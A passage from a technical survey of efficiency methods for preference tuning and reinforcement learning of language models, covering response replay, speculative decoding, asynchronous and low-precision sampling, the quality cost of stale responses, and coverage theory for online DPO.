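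Despite its buffer, SAPO probably doesn't reduce the number of responses generated. It adds one batch of pairs to the buffer for every batch it trains on, so if the batches are the same size, it uses each pair about once on average. SAPO does generate less text by writing segments instead of whole responses, but it doesn't reduce training. Yin and colleagues say that SPIN takes longer to train but give no timings.

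### Reset Replay: undoing part of the training

Liu and colleagues try to prevent overfitting by partly undoing the training before each new pass over a batch. By default, Reset Replay makes three passes, each of which works like this:

1. The policy writes five responses to each prompt, and a reward model picks the best and the worst as a new pair.
2. For most prompts, the developer uses a pair from the original dataset instead. The share of original pairs falls from 83% in the first pass to 50% in the third.
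3. The developer resets some of the policy's weights to halfway between their current and their initial values.
4. The policy trains on the pairs with a mixture of the DPO loss and ordinary supervised fine-tuning on the chosen responses.

The reset affects only the output projections, one of the sets of weights in each layer. On GSM8K, resetting only the output projections gave a score of 43.0, while resetting all layers gave 37.8, almost the same as before training.

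Liu and colleagues also counted dormant neurons, whose activity hardly varies from one token to the next. After 200 steps, 59% of the neurons in a Llama model were dormant with ordinary DPO and 17% with Reset Replay. They take this as evidence that resets preserve the model's ability to learn.

The table shows average scores on six mathematics benchmarks. Iterative DPO generated new responses in three rounds but used no resets.

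| Starting model | Before training | DPO | Iterative DPO | Reset Replay |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-3B | 25.55 | 26.05 | 27.20 | 28.35 |
| Phi-3-mini | 23.42 | 22.22 | 22.17 | 23.70 |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 37.12 | 37.13 | 36.88 | 37.95 |

Reset Replay beat iterative DPO by 1.1 to 1.5 points, but DPO's penalty on drift was very weak in these runs (β = 0.01). With β = 1, ordinary DPO scored 39.6 on Qwen2.5-3B, higher than the table's 37.95 for Reset Replay. The paper's comparison with stronger penalties gives Reset Replay a score of 39.9 instead. Nearly all of the difference between the two Reset Replay scores comes from two benchmarks with 30 and 40 problems, where it amounts to two extra correct answers on each. On Llama, ordinary DPO scored 27.5 with the best penalty, still about a point below Reset Replay.

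As Liu and colleagues describe the algorithm, Reset Replay reduces neither generation nor training, although they write that it avoids the cost of generating large amounts of new data. In every pass, the policy generates five new responses to every prompt, including prompts for which the developer then uses an original pair. Skipping those prompts would avoid two-thirds of the generation. Liu and colleagues also report that five passes took 66% more time than three, as one would expect if each pass repeated the whole process, including generation. Ten passes made the results worse even with resets.

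### A loss designed for old responses

Ritter and colleagues changed the loss instead. Their method, OAPL, starts from the same objective as DPO but measures the KL divergence from π_gen, the model that generated the responses. The exact solution gives a target for every response, and the loss is the squared distance from it:

( β · log( π(y|x) / π_gen(y|x) ) − ( R(x, y) − V ) )²

V = β · log( average of exp(R/β) over the responses to the prompt )

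If one of four responses is correct and has a reward of 1, the others have a reward of 0, and β = 1, then V is 0.357. The loss is then lowest when the policy is 1.9 times as likely as π_gen to write the correct response and 0.7 times as likely to write each of the wrong ones. If repeated updates overshoot these targets, the loss rises and its gradient pulls the policy back, which neither clipping nor the DPO loss does.

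Ritter and colleagues tested reuse on programming problems with a 14-billion-parameter model. In the first round, the model wrote eight responses to each problem and trained on them once, which took about 400 updates. In the second round, it wrote new responses to 4,000 problems and trained on those responses four times. This model matched or slightly outperformed DeepCoder, which other developers had trained from the same starting model with a version of GRPO. OAPL used about 200,000 responses and DeepCoder about 650,000, or 580,000 if each of DeepCoder's shorter responses counts as half a response.

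OAPL therefore cut generation by about two-thirds in this comparison, and it probably cut training as well. If the second round also had eight responses per problem, the policy processed at most about 300,000 responses in training, counting repeats. The loss and the schedule changed too, so it is unclear how much of the saving comes from reuse. The comparison may also favor OAPL slightly, since Ritter and colleagues chose the best of four checkpoints and could not reproduce DeepCoder's published score.

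### Replay buffers for reasoning models

Other recent work adds replay buffers to GRPO and similar algorithms. The results come from mathematics and other reasoning tasks, where a program can often check the answer, so they may not carry over to chat.

Tian, Su and colleagues (2026) found in *ReFlow* that simply reusing a fixed share of the previous step's responses slowed learning on mathematics and made the final model worse. Their system instead limits the share of reused responses in a batch and gives them less weight. If half of the responses in a batch are old and each counts half as much as a new one, the old ones contribute a third of the gradient. ReFlow processed up to 2.06 times as many training samples per second as other systems, with similar or better final models on mathematical reasoning and agent tasks. Reusing responses reduces the computation needed for generation but not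 for training. Part of the speed-up also comes from moving GPUs between generation and training as needed.

In *Rollout-Level Advantage-Prioritized Experience Replay for GRPO* (2026), Yoo, Park and colleagues select the responses with the strongest learning signal for reuse. If one of eight responses to a problem is correct, its advantage is seven times as large in magnitude as that of each wrong one, and it is about 2.6 times as likely to be drawn from the buffer of past responses. Responses leave the buffer after ten steps. On five mathematics benchmarks, the method raised the average score of a 4-billion-parameter model from 27.8 to 29.4, but the standard deviations between runs were 1.0 and 2.3 points. Each step adds old responses to a full batch of new ones, so the method saves no generation per step and increases the amount of training by up to half.

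How long a response stays useful depends on how quickly the policy changes. *Freshness-Aware Prioritized Experience Replay for LLM/VLM Reinforcement Learning* (2026) derives that, with importance ratios, a stored response's contribution to learning falls exponentially with the KL divergence between the old and new policies. At a divergence of 1, a response contributes at most 37% as much as a new one. A divergence of 0.002 per token adds up to 1 over 500 tokens. According to *Buffer Matters* (2026), when a buffer mixes responses from many versions of the policy, the differences between versions also add noise that can make training less stable.

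### Storing prompts instead of responses

A developer can avoid stale responses by storing only useful prompts and having the current policy answer them again. *Prompt Replay* (Baroian and Berger, 2026) does this with GRPO on mathematics problems. Its buffer keeps problems that the policy solves in 25% to 75% of its attempts and favors those closest to 50%. GRPO provides no training signal when the responses to a problem are all correct or all wrong, and drawing from the buffer makes such problems less likely. Up to three-quarters of each batch comes from the buffer, and a problem can return up to 15 times, with at least ten steps between uses.

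Prompt Replay still generates 16 new responses each time it reuses a prompt, so it doesn't reduce generation or training for a batch of a given size. It can reduce both if the policy reaches a given score in fewer batches. In tests on Llama-3.2-3B and Qwen3-8B, accuracy rose faster at first but then leveled off. In two of the three experiments, ordinary training eventually reached an accuracy about 2 points higher. Baroian and Berger suspect this happened because they repeated problems too often.

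Baroian and Berger also found that a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen2.5-Math model learned as well from the same 32 problems at every step as from a dataset of 13,000. They discarded their results for this model because earlier research had found that Qwen2.5 models can improve even with random rewards. Liu and colleagues used a larger model from the same family to compare Reset Replay with other training methods. Reset Replay's average score of 47.8, against 46.9 for the next best comparable method, is therefore weak evidence for replay.

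Prompt Replay would probably save less in preference tuning for chat. A reward model almost always gives two responses different scores, so nearly every prompt produces a usable pair, and there are few useless prompts to avoid.

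## Keeping responses fresh and sampling them faster

The methods so far save time by training the policy on older, fewer or repeated responses, so a developer who adopts one has to check whether the model got worse. Another approach leaves the training data unchanged and generates each response faster. Iso and colleagues argue for this by expressing learning speed as the work a system completes per hour multiplied by how much the policy learns from that work. Stale or reused responses increase the work done per hour but may reduce how much the policy learns from it. A faster sampler that draws from exactly the same distribution also increases the work done per hour, without affecting how much the policy learns from it.

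### Inference engines

The largest gain comes from inference engines such as vLLM, which many developers already use. Noukhovitch and colleagues found that generation with a training library was 12 times slower than with vLLM at 7 billion parameters. If generation takes 70% of a round with vLLM, going back to the training library would make the round 8.7 times as long, and generation would take 97% of it.

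Continuous batching is one reason inference engines sample responses faster. After each token, the engine replaces any finished responses with new ones instead of waiting for the longest response in the batch to end.

The other reason is better use of memory. Suppose the key-value cache takes half a megabyte per token and the GPU has 40 gigabytes free for it. A program that reserves space for the longest allowed response, say 2,048 tokens, can generate only 39 responses at once. If the responses hold 500 tokens on average, the same memory could fit about 160. *Efficient Memory Management for Large Language Model Serving with PagedAttention* (2023), the paper that introduced vLLM, gets close to that number by dividing the cache into small blocks that can lie anywhere in memory. The engine assigns a new block only when a response needs one, so it wastes almost no memory. The paper reports 2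 to 4 times the throughput of the best earlier systems, with no effect on accuracy.

Preference tuning also needs several responses to each prompt. According to *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI*, vLLM processes the prompt once and shares the stored results among all the responses.

Continuous batching helps less in training than in serving users, because a round has a fixed number of responses. Wang and colleagues point out that once the last responses have started, the engine has nothing to replace those that finish. They therefore move unfinished responses between GPUs. In one example they measured, one copy of the model had 24 responses left and another had one. Moving five from the first to the second raised their combined speed from 1,556 to 2,180 tokens per second. None of these techniques changes the distribution of the responses.

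### Speculative decoding

A large model takes almost as long to process one token as to process four, because the GPU spends most of the time reading weights. Leviathan, Kalman and Matias (2022), in *Fast Inference from Transformers via Speculative Decoding*, use this to generate several tokens per pass:

1. A small, fast draft model writes the next k tokens one at a time.
2. The policy processes all k tokens in a single pass, which gives its own probability for each.
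3. Going from left to right, the sampler accepts each token with probability min(1, q/p), where p is the draft model's probability for the token and q is the policy's.
4. At the first rejection, the sampler discards the remaining draft and draws a replacement with probability proportional to max(0, q − p). If it accepts every token, the same pass supplies one more token from the policy.

Each pass produces between 1 and k + 1 tokens. For example, the text so far might be "The weather is", and the draft model might propose "very nice today".

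| Drafted token | Draft model's probability p | Policy's probability q | Chance of acceptance |
|---|---|---|---|
| very | 0.50 | 0.60 | 1 |
| nice | 0.80 | 0.40 | 0.50 |
| today | 0.60 | 0.45 | 0.75 |

The sampler always keeps "very", keeps "very nice" half the time, and keeps all three tokens with probability 0.5 × 0.75 = 0.375. Each pass also adds one replacement or extra token, so this draft produces on average 1 + 0.5 + 0.375 + 1, or about 2.9, tokens per pass.

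Suppose that only three tokens can follow "very", and that the draft model is twice as likely as the policy to write "nice". This difference doesn't affect the final text.

| Token | p | q | Drafted and accepted | Drawn after a rejection | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| nice | 0.8 | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0 | 0.4 |
| cold | 0.1 | 0.4 | 0.1 | 0.3 | 0.4 |
| wet | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.2 |

For any two distributions, the total probability of producing each token equals the policy's own probability. If the draft model gives a token probability p and the policy gives it q, the chance of drafting and accepting it is p · min(1, q/p), which is the smaller of p and q. The overall chance of a rejection equals the sum of max(0, q − p) over all tokens, so the replacement step adds exactly max(0, q − p) to each token's probability. The two terms always add up to q, so a poor draft model slows sampling without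 changing the distribution of responses.

If the sampler accepts each drafted token with an average probability α, independently of the others, the expected number of tokens per pass is

(1 − α^(k+1)) / (1 − α)

With k = 3 and α = 0.8, each pass of the large model yields 2.95 tokens on average. The speed-up is smaller than 2.95 times because drafting also takes time. Leviathan and colleagues made an 11-billion-parameter model 2 to 3 times as fast on translation and summarization.

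### Changing policies and large batches

The average acceptance rate α measures how much the two distributions overlap. During training, the policy changes with every update, so a fixed draft model may become a worse match for it. If α falls from 0.8 to 0.6, a pass with k = 3 produces 2.18 tokens instead of 2.95.

Iso and colleagues tested how much this matters in their GRPO runs on mathematics. They used EAGLE-3, a small network that drafts tokens from the policy's internal activations. A draft model trained on general chat data made generation 1.51 times as fast for the base model and 1.19 times as fast for the reasoning model. Training it on responses to the same mathematics problems instead raised these figures to 1.77 and 1.53. Updating the draft model during the run helped the chat version somewhat (1.63 and 1.26) but made almost no difference to the mathematics version. A good initial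 match with the policy seems to have mattered more than updating the draft model during the run, even though the base model's answers grew much longer during training.

Large batches are a more serious problem. Speculative decoding uses arithmetic capacity that would otherwise be idle, but a GPU generating hundreds of responses has little to spare. In the extreme case, processing four tokens per response takes four times as long as processing one. With k = 3 and α = 0.8, the sampler then produces 2.95 tokens in the time it would normally take to produce 4, so generation runs at 0.74 times its normal speed. Iso and colleagues found that large batches reduce the speed of long drafts most.

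| Draft length k | Base model: tokens per pass | Base model: generation speed-up | Reasoning model: tokens per pass | Reasoning model: generation speed-up |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 3.32 | 1.77 | 2.77 | 1.53 |
| 5 | 4.35 | 1.44 | 3.23 | 0.84 |
| 7 | 5.06 | 1.21 | 3.48 | 0.71 |

Longer drafts produced more tokens per pass but slowed generation, and for the reasoning model they were slower than no drafting. Drafting from short sequences of tokens (n-grams) instead of a model takes even less computation and produced 2.47 and 2.05 tokens per pass, but generation took 1.4 and 2.0 times as long as without it.

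This weakens the case for combining speculative decoding with large batches. However, even a large batch ends with only a few long responses still being generated, which leaves the GPUs with plenty of spare capacity.

### Speed-ups over whole training runs

Wang and colleagues' RLHFSpec adjusts how many drafted tokens the policy checks based on the number of responses in progress. At each step, the draft model proposes a tree of possible continuations. The system estimates each token's chance of acceptance from the draft model's probabilities, predicts how long the check will take, and selects the number of tokens that should yield the most accepted tokens per second. It checks few tokens per response when many responses are in progress, and more as they finish.

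They tested it with Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on eight L40S GPUs, using chat and mathematics prompts. The baselines were two widely used training systems, OpenRLHF and Verl, and a version with ordinary speculative decoding. The table shows the highest speed-ups, listing chat first and mathematics second.

| Baseline | Generation | Whole training process |
|---|---|---|
| OpenRLHF | 2.52, 2.65 | 3.01, 2.97 |
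| Verl | 2.16, 2.32 | 1.50, 1.43 |
| Ordinary speculative decoding | 2.02, 1.97 | 1.37, 1.35 |

The comparison with OpenRLHF reflects more than faster generation, because speeding up one stage cannot speed up the whole process by a larger factor than that stage. Wang and colleagues explain that OpenRLHF ran short of memory and had to train in very small batches, which slowed its training. Verl is the fairer baseline because they built RLHFSpec on top of it.

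On average, RLHFSpec generated responses 2.10 times as fast as Verl on chat and 2.17 times as fast on mathematics. Wang and colleagues report that generation takes at least 68.4% of the total time. With that share, the speed-up formula gives 1.56 for chat and 1.58 for mathematics over the whole process, but they measured 1.47 and 1.42. The measured values would fit generation shares of about 61% and 55%. Either generation took a smaller share of the time in these runs, or RLHFSpec slowed another part of the process.

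In a breakdown of the gains, ordinary speculative decoding raised generation throughput by a factor of only 1.18. Adapting the draft brought this to 1.95, and moving responses between GPUs brought it to 2.32. Wang and colleagues measured only throughput, so the claim that quality is unchanged rests on the mathematical argument above.

Iso and colleagues compared quality with and without speculative decoding. In both cases, accuracy on a set of competition problems rose from about 3% to 33% for the base model and from about 60% to 70% for the reasoning model. The speed-up formula that matched their timings for the base model also fits the reasoning model.

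| Run | Generation (seconds) | Generation speed-up | Whole step (seconds) | Predicted step speed-up | Measured step speed-up |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 100.0 → 56.6 | 1.77 | 151.2 → 107.5 | 1.40 | 1.41 |
| Reasoning model | 133.6 → 87.0 | 1.54 | 185.3 → 137.4 | 1.34 | 1.35 |

The base model produced 3.32 tokens per pass. If drafting had taken no time and each pass had taken as long as before, generation could have been up to 3.32 times as fast, which would have made the step 1.86 times as fast. Drafting and slower passes reduced the possible time saving by more than a third.

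Speculative decoding saves less time in asynchronous training, because much of the generation already runs alongside the model updates. When responses were one update old, speculative decoding shortened a step from 75.0 to 60.5 seconds, a 1.24-fold speed-up. Using a performance simulator, Iso and colleagues also project a 2.5-fold speed-up for a 235-billion-parameter model on 2,048 GPUs, but they advise readers to look at the trends rather than the absolute values.

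Runs with very long responses may gain more. Gholipour and colleagues list a method called TLT, which uses idle GPUs for the draft model. Its reported end-to-end speed-up is 1.7 to 2.1 times on reasoning models with 7 to 32 billion parameters.

### SPEC-RL: last epoch's responses as drafts

When a training run passes over its prompts several times, the policy's previous response to each prompt can serve as a draft for the next one. *SPEC-RL* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) found that in mathematics runs, about half of the tokens in a response overlapped with the previous epoch's response in the second epoch, rising to about 70% later on.

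Their method, SPEC-RL, has the current policy compute its probability for every token of the old response in one parallel pass. It then accepts the tokens from left to right, each with probability

min( 1, ℓ · π(token) / π_old(token) )

where π_old is the policy that wrote the old response and ℓ is a constant called lenience. At the first rejection, SPEC-RL discards the rest of the response, and the current policy writes a new ending. Higher lenience keeps more of the old text.

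As described, SPEC-RL's rule with ℓ = 1 does not ensure exact consistency with the current policy, although Liu and colleagues write that it does. After a rejection, exact speculative decoding draws the replacement token from max(0, q − p). SPEC-RL draws it from the current policy's ordinary distribution q, so it can draw the token it has just rejected again. The earlier example shows this effect if p now stands for the old policy.

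| Token | Old policy | Current policy | SPEC-RL, ℓ = 1 | SPEC-RL, ℓ = e^0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| nice | 0.80 | 0.40 | 0.56 | 0.72 |
| cold | 0.10 | 0.40 | 0.26 | 0.16 |
| wet | 0.10 | 0.20 | 0.18 | 0.13 |

At ℓ = 1, the sampler rejects "nice" in 40% of cases but draws it again in 40% of those, which brings its probability to 0.40 + 0.16 = 0.56. The responses therefore follow a distribution between those of the two policies. Drawing the first replacement token from max(0, q − p) would remove this error with little extra computation. A subtler problem would remain, because exact sampling needs a draft that has not influenced the policy, and the policy has already trained on the old response.

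Liu and colleagues varied the lenience in GRPO runs with a 1.7-billion-parameter model. The average score covers seven benchmarks, five of them in mathematics.

| Method | Generation speed-up | Average score |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary GRPO | 1.00 | 46.7 |
| SPEC-RL, ℓ = 1 | 1.22 | 46.6 |
| SPEC-RL, ℓ = e^0.2 | 1.86 | 47.3 |
| SPEC-RL, ℓ = e^0.5 | 2.29 | 48.0 |
| SPEC-RL, ℓ = e | 2.91 | 45.4 |
| SPEC-RL, keeping every old response | 14.86 | 40.1 |
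| Cutting old responses at a random point | 2.35 | 43.1 |

Most of the speed-up comes from lenience, which moves the responses further from the current policy. Moderate lenience did no visible harm, and it clearly outperformed cutting old responses at random for about the same speed-up. The gain of 1.3 points over ordinary GRPO is less convincing, because ℓ = e^0.5 was the best of seven settings on the same benchmarks. Across nine combinations of model and algorithm, generation was 2.31 times as fast on average. If generation takes 70% of the time, a whole step is at most 1.66 times as fast.

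SPEC-RL saves nothing the first time a prompt is used. It could suit workloads like Iso and colleagues', where a run returns to the same mathematics problems, but it would not help iterative DPO runs that use each prompt once. Chat responses may also overlap less between epochs than solutions to mathematics problems do.

### Overlapping the stages of one step

Scoring can overlap with generation even within a single response. In *OPPO*, the policy sends each response to the reward model in pieces while it writes the rest. The reward model processes each piece as it arrives but scores only the complete response, so the overlap doesn't change the responses, the scores or the PPO update. Pieces of about 500 tokens worked best, because smaller ones made the GPUs switch tasks too often and larger ones left little to overlap.

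This change alone made PPO training 1.2 times as fast with a 7-billion-parameter model and 1.3 times with a 3-billion-parameter one. Online DPO with a fast reward model would gain much less.

OPPO's second technique gives up some freshness. If a PPO update needs B responses, the system starts a few more and updates the policy as soon as any B have finished. It keeps the unfinished ones and continues them in the next step with the updated policy. About 78% of responses were not deferred, 20% were deferred one step, and about 1% were deferred longer. The number of extra responses shrinks when the reward stops rising. This technique alone made training 1.6 times as fast for the larger model and about 2.1 times as fast for the smaller one.

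Together, the two techniques were 1.8 to 2.8 times as fast as TRL, a popular training library. The advantage over stronger systems was much smaller. A step took 99.8 seconds with OPPO, 120.5 with the faster of two Verl configurations and 109.9 with AReaL, an asynchronous system. OPPO was therefore 1.21 times as fast as Verl and 1.10 times as fast as AReaL. Final accuracy on five benchmarks was about the same as with TRL.

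*OPPO* argues that the second technique would also work for online DPO, but its supporting evidence is a PPO run with a rule-based reward. DPO needs both responses to complete a pair, so one long response would delay the whole pair.

### Low-precision sampling

Training usually stores each number in a 16-bit format called BF16. An 8-bit format, FP8, halves the data the GPU has to read and can double the speed of its arithmetic. Several training systems therefore generate responses in 8 bits and train in 16.

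Rounding the weights changes the policy slightly, so the responses come from a different distribution even when the generating copy is up to date. The difference adds up over a response. If the two versions have a KL divergence of 0.0002 per token, the total is 0.1 over a 500-token chat response but 3.2 over 16,000 tokens of reasoning.

Xi, Ruan and colleagues (2026) found in *Jet-RL* that this mismatch can make training fail. On mathematics problems, 8-bit sampling with 16-bit training did as well as using 16 bits for both when responses were shorter than about 4,000 tokens. It did worse when responses could be up to 8,000 tokens long, and with a limit of 16,000, accuracy collapsed after 20 updates. Careful calibration could make the 8-bit model more accurate, but it can take tens of minutes and the developer would have to repeat it after every update.

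Their solution, Jet-RL, also runs the trainer's forward pass in 8 bits, with the same rounding as the sampler. It keeps a 16-bit master copy of the weights so that rounding doesn't erase small updates. The table shows average benchmark scores.

| Model and training data | Longest response (tokens) | 16-bit throughout | 8-bit sampling, 16-bit training | Jet-RL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B, GSM8K and MATH | 8,000 | 23.2 | 13.0 | 25.2 |
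| Qwen2.5-7B, GSM8K and MATH | 8,000 | 56.9 | failed | 55.9 |
| Qwen3-8B-Base, GSM8K and MATH | 8,000 | 63.8 | 60.9 | 62.7 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, GSM8K and MATH | 16,000 | 58.7 | 53.7 | 55.7 |
| Qwen3-8B-Base, GSM8K and MATH | 16,000 | 64.0 | failed | 61.3 |
| Qwen3-8B-Base, DeepMATH | 16,000 | 54.6 | 44.3 | 53.7 |

Jet-RL beat the mixed set-up in every run but usually scored 1 to 3 points below 16-bit training. Length alone cannot explain the failures, because the mixed set-up failed on Qwen2.5-7B with the shorter limit and finished with the longer one. Xi and colleagues suggest that difficulty also matters, because rounding errors more easily alter a model's output when its next token is uncertain.

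The time saved is modest for small models. 8-bit generation was 1.10 to 1.12 times as fast for an 8-billion-parameter model and up to 1.33 times as fast for a 32-billion-parameter model. A whole Jet-RL step was 1.16 times as fast at 8 billion parameters, partly because training became 1.41 times as fast. If generation takes 70% of the time, making it 1.1 times as fast speeds up the step by only 7%.

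The mismatch may harm online DPO less than it harmed these runs. Chat responses are usually far shorter than 4,000 tokens, and the trainer, rather than the sampler, can compute all the probabilities in the DPO loss, so rounding in the sampler affects only which responses the policy learns from. Xi and colleagues trained only on mathematics, so they did not test this.

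## How much quality is lost when responses are old

Large batches, partial regeneration, asynchronous training and reuse all train the policy on responses from earlier versions of itself. Researchers disagree about how much quality this loses. Some think a policy can learn about its own mistakes only from responses it would write now. *Understanding the performance gap between online and offline alignment algorithms* (Tang, Guo and colleagues, 2024) compared online training with training on fixed datasets and concluded that on-policy sampling is pivotal. Others think moderately old responses work nearly as well, and Meta's semi-online runs support this view, at least for short refresh intervals. *Humanline* (Liu, Muennighoff and Ethayarajh, 2025) goes further and calls the online–offline distinction incidental. It reports that training on offline data with modified losses matched online training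 and ran up to six times faster.

Part of the disagreement comes from the word "off-policy", which covers both the policy's own old responses and responses from other models. The term "on-policy" is just as loose, and *What Matters in Data for DPO?* (2025) counts responses from a recent checkpoint as on-policy. Many experiments also train on old responses several times but on new ones only once, which makes it hard to isolate the effect of age.

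### Putting the methods on one scale

Average staleness gives a rough way to compare the methods.

| Method | Average staleness | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Generating for s updates at once | (s − 1)/2 updates | 4.5 at s = 10, 31.5 at s = 64 |
| One-step asynchronous training | 1 update | 1 |
| Regenerating a random share ρ each round | (1 − ρ)/ρ rounds | 0.43 at ρ = 0.7, 1 at ρ = 0.5 |

The last formula holds because a pair is k rounds old with probability ρ(1 − ρ)^k. Responses in one-step asynchronous training are about as stale as responses refreshed every three updates.

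Partial regeneration uses far older responses because each round contains many updates. At 64 prompts per update, for example, one of Chen and colleagues' 48,000-prompt rounds would take 750 updates. Responses would be about 375 updates old on average even with full regeneration, and regenerating a random half each round would eventually add another 750. Their runs were too short to reach that age. By the third round after a full regeneration, the average extra age is 0.875 rounds. OPTune can exceed this if it keeps choosing the same low-scoring half, since the other half would be three rounds old. Even so, regenerating a random half barely lowered their AlpacaEval score.

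In asynchronous systems, a response's age also varies from one response to the next. *Where Does Staleness Accumulate?* (2026) separates the updates that happen while the model is writing a response from those that happen while the finished response waits for training, and better scheduling can shorten only the wait.

### Measuring drift instead of counting updates

A count of updates ignores how far each one moves the policy. Song and colleagues write the difference between the policy's weights and those of the generating copy as the sum, over the updates since the last refresh, of

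learning rate × optimizer step

Ten small updates can matter less than one large one, and steps in opposite directions partly cancel out. In one set of GRPO runs on a 3-billion-parameter model with s = 32, training collapsed after 320 updates at a learning rate of 1 × 10⁻⁷ but was still stable after about 1,400 at 8 × 10⁻⁸. The average staleness was 15.5 updates in both cases.

The KL divergence between the generating copy and the policy measures the change in behavior directly. A developer can estimate it by averaging

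log π_gen(token) − log π(token)

over the tokens of the stored responses, where π_gen is the model that wrote them. This takes one parallel pass through the policy. If the generating copy also serves as the reference model, online DPO already computes both terms.

Pan (2026) logged this quantity in *Probe the Harness* while training a 1.5-billion-parameter model on grade-school mathematics. With GRPO, a refresh interval of 96 and no correction for old data, the quantity reached 7 to 9 per token before the first refresh. At that point, the policy typically gave the stored tokens less than a thousandth of the probability they had when they were generated. Accuracy peaked at 73% to 74% and then fell below 30% in all three runs. With an interval of 64, the same algorithm finished at 74% to 78%.

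In Pan's successful runs, the refresh interval multiplied by the learning rate was 40 times the level at which Song and colleagues' Llama models collapsed, although Pan's runs lasted only 100 updates. A combination that is safe for one model may therefore be a poor guide for another.

This estimate can miss changes in the policy because it uses only responses that the old model wrote. If the policy has started to write a kind of response that the old model almost never produced, the stored data will contain hardly any examples of it.

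### Online DPO on responses up to 63 updates old

Noukhovitch and colleagues ran the most direct test of staleness in preference tuning, on their task of summarizing Reddit posts. They used a 6.7-billion-parameter reward model as the "gold" standard of quality. They relabelled a preference dataset with this model and trained a smaller reward model on the new labels. Only the smaller model scored responses during training, and they used the gold model to compare the policy's summaries with human-written ones.

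Each run made 256 updates with batches of 512, and the refresh interval s ranged from 1 to 64. At s = 64, the policy generated responses only four times per run.

With PPO, the win rate fell as the interval grew, but s = 1 and s = 2 gave similar results. The researchers also tested online DPO and RLOO, a simpler relative of PPO that estimates the expected reward from other sampled responses instead of training a second network. PPO was best when every response was current, but both PPO and RLOO got much worse with older responses. Online DPO was the most robust to old responses. At s = 4 it reached a higher win rate at a lower KL divergence than the others, and at s = 64 it was the only one that still learned a reasonable amount.

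Noukhovitch and colleagues suggest that online DPO is robust to old data because it contrasts the two responses it uses per prompt. To check whether using two responses was enough to explain its advantage, they also sampled two responses and fine-tuned the policy on only the better one. This method was not very robust to old data.

Larger policies lost less quality when trained on old responses. With 410 million parameters, the policies trained at s = 16 and s = 32 ended far from the best combination of win rate and KL divergence. With 2.8 billion, even the worst policy, at s = 64, came quite close. A larger reward model did not have this effect. It let the policy reach the same win rate at a lower KL divergence, but the smallest reward model gave the highest win rate at s = 64.

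These results are encouraging for online DPO, but they come from small models and short summaries. The drift measure compares the policy with the supervised fine-tuned model rather than with the generating copy, so larger policies may have changed less between refreshes. Every run also stopped after the same number of updates. A policy trained on old responses might have caught up with further updates in the time saved.

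Old responses do more harm in studies of GRPO on tasks with checkable answers. In *GAC* (2026), the accuracy of ordinary GRPO dropped substantially at a staleness of 16 updates, and training collapsed at 32. Two methods designed for old data also fell 4 to 5 points behind on-policy training on an 8-billion-parameter model. A new method that adjusts the gradients reached 53.7%, compared with 53.8% for on-policy training. *Where Does Staleness Accumulate?* found that allowing older responses slowed early training. Pan's runs at s = 96 collapsed without a correction, but they ended at 76% to 79% when the loss weighted each token by its importance ratio, capped at 2. Online DPO seems to need such a correction less.

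*DORA* (2026) points out that old responses can look worse than new ones because they tend to be for harder problems. In its asynchronous runs, 58.9% of current responses were correct, compared with 55.6% of those one update old. Harder problems need longer responses, which are more likely to still be in progress when an update happens. Among problems of similar difficulty, the gap was below 0.6 points. The older responses were therefore about as accurate as current ones on comparable problems, but this doesn't show that the policy learned as much from them.

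### Why fixed datasets do worse

Tang and colleagues at Google DeepMind compared offline and online training on four preference datasets. Both used the IPO loss, and only the source of the responses differed. IPO is related to DPO, but it trains toward a fixed gap between the chosen and rejected responses instead of continually widening it.

Online and offline training both eventually over-optimized, with win rates rising and then falling as the policy drifted. But online training generally had a higher win rate at the same KL divergence, and its peak was higher on all four datasets. The setup somewhat favored offline training, since Tang and colleagues tried many settings for it and only one for online training.

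This result isn't obvious, because the online runs had no additional human judgments. Their labels came from a preference model trained on the same human comparisons that the offline runs used. Tang and colleagues tested five possible explanations for the result.

| Possible explanation | Finding |
|---|---|
| Online data is more diverse | Not convincing on its own |
| The fixed dataset contains poor responses | Not convincing on its own |
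| Offline policies are worse at telling good responses from bad | Offline policies were better at this but wrote worse responses |
| The loss relies on contrasting pairs | The gap persisted with another kind of loss |
| The policy is too small | The gap persisted in larger policies |

Training offline on responses similar to those of the starting policy did help. Some of the gap therefore seems to depend on which model wrote the responses rather than on their age. A developer can get that part of the benefit by generating a single batch from the starting policy before training.

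### What coverage theory proves

DPO's loss has the same minimum whichever model writes the responses, provided that data is unlimited, the labels follow the Bradley–Terry model, and every response has some chance of appearing. With limited data, the result depends on coverage, which is how often the dataset contains the responses that a better policy would write. *The Importance of Online Data* used coverage to compare online reinforcement learning with offline methods such as DPO. The later *Coverage Improvement and Fast Convergence of On-policy Preference Learning* studies how coverage changes as the policy learns.

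Suppose the ideal policy would ask a clarifying question in half of its responses to a vague prompt, but the starting model does so in only 1%. A pair of responses can be used to learn the value of asking only if one response asks and the other doesn't. If a share p of responses ask, then a share 2p(1 − p) of pairs meet this condition.

| Model that writes the responses | Share that asks | Useful pairs | Compared with the ideal policy |
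|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 1% | 2% | 25 times fewer |
| After one round | 20% | 32% | 1.6 times fewer |
| Ideal policy | 50% | 50% | – |

The first round has few useful pairs, but if they are enough to raise the share to 20%, the next round has 16 times as many. A fixed dataset would remain at 2%.

The paper generalizes this by describing each response with a list of numbers, its features. The coverage constant C is the smallest number for which

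V(π*) ⪯ C · V(π)

where V measures how much the features vary among a policy's responses and π* is the ideal policy. In words, there is no combination of features that varies more than C times as much under the ideal policy as under the policy π that writes the data. A smaller C is better. In the example, C is about 25 at first and 1.6 after one round.

The main theorems concern how many labelled pairs a policy needs to get within a distance ε of the ideal one. Let R bound how far away it can start, and let C be the worst coverage within that distance. Leaving out constants and some smaller factors, the requirements are

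fixed dataset from the starting model: C/ε²

new responses in every round: the larger of R²/ε² and C · ln(R/ε)

With C = 10,000, R = 5 and ε = 0.1, this gives 1,000,000 pairs for a fixed dataset and about 39,000 with new responses. Both methods need more pairs when the starting model has poor coverage, but offline training needs many more as ε gets smaller.

The proof needs several assumptions:

- Preferences follow the Bradley–Terry model exactly, and the labels come from the true preferences.
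- The policy is the starting model multiplied by an exponential of a weighted sum of fixed features, and some choice of weights gives the ideal policy.
- The ideal policy's responses vary in every feature direction.
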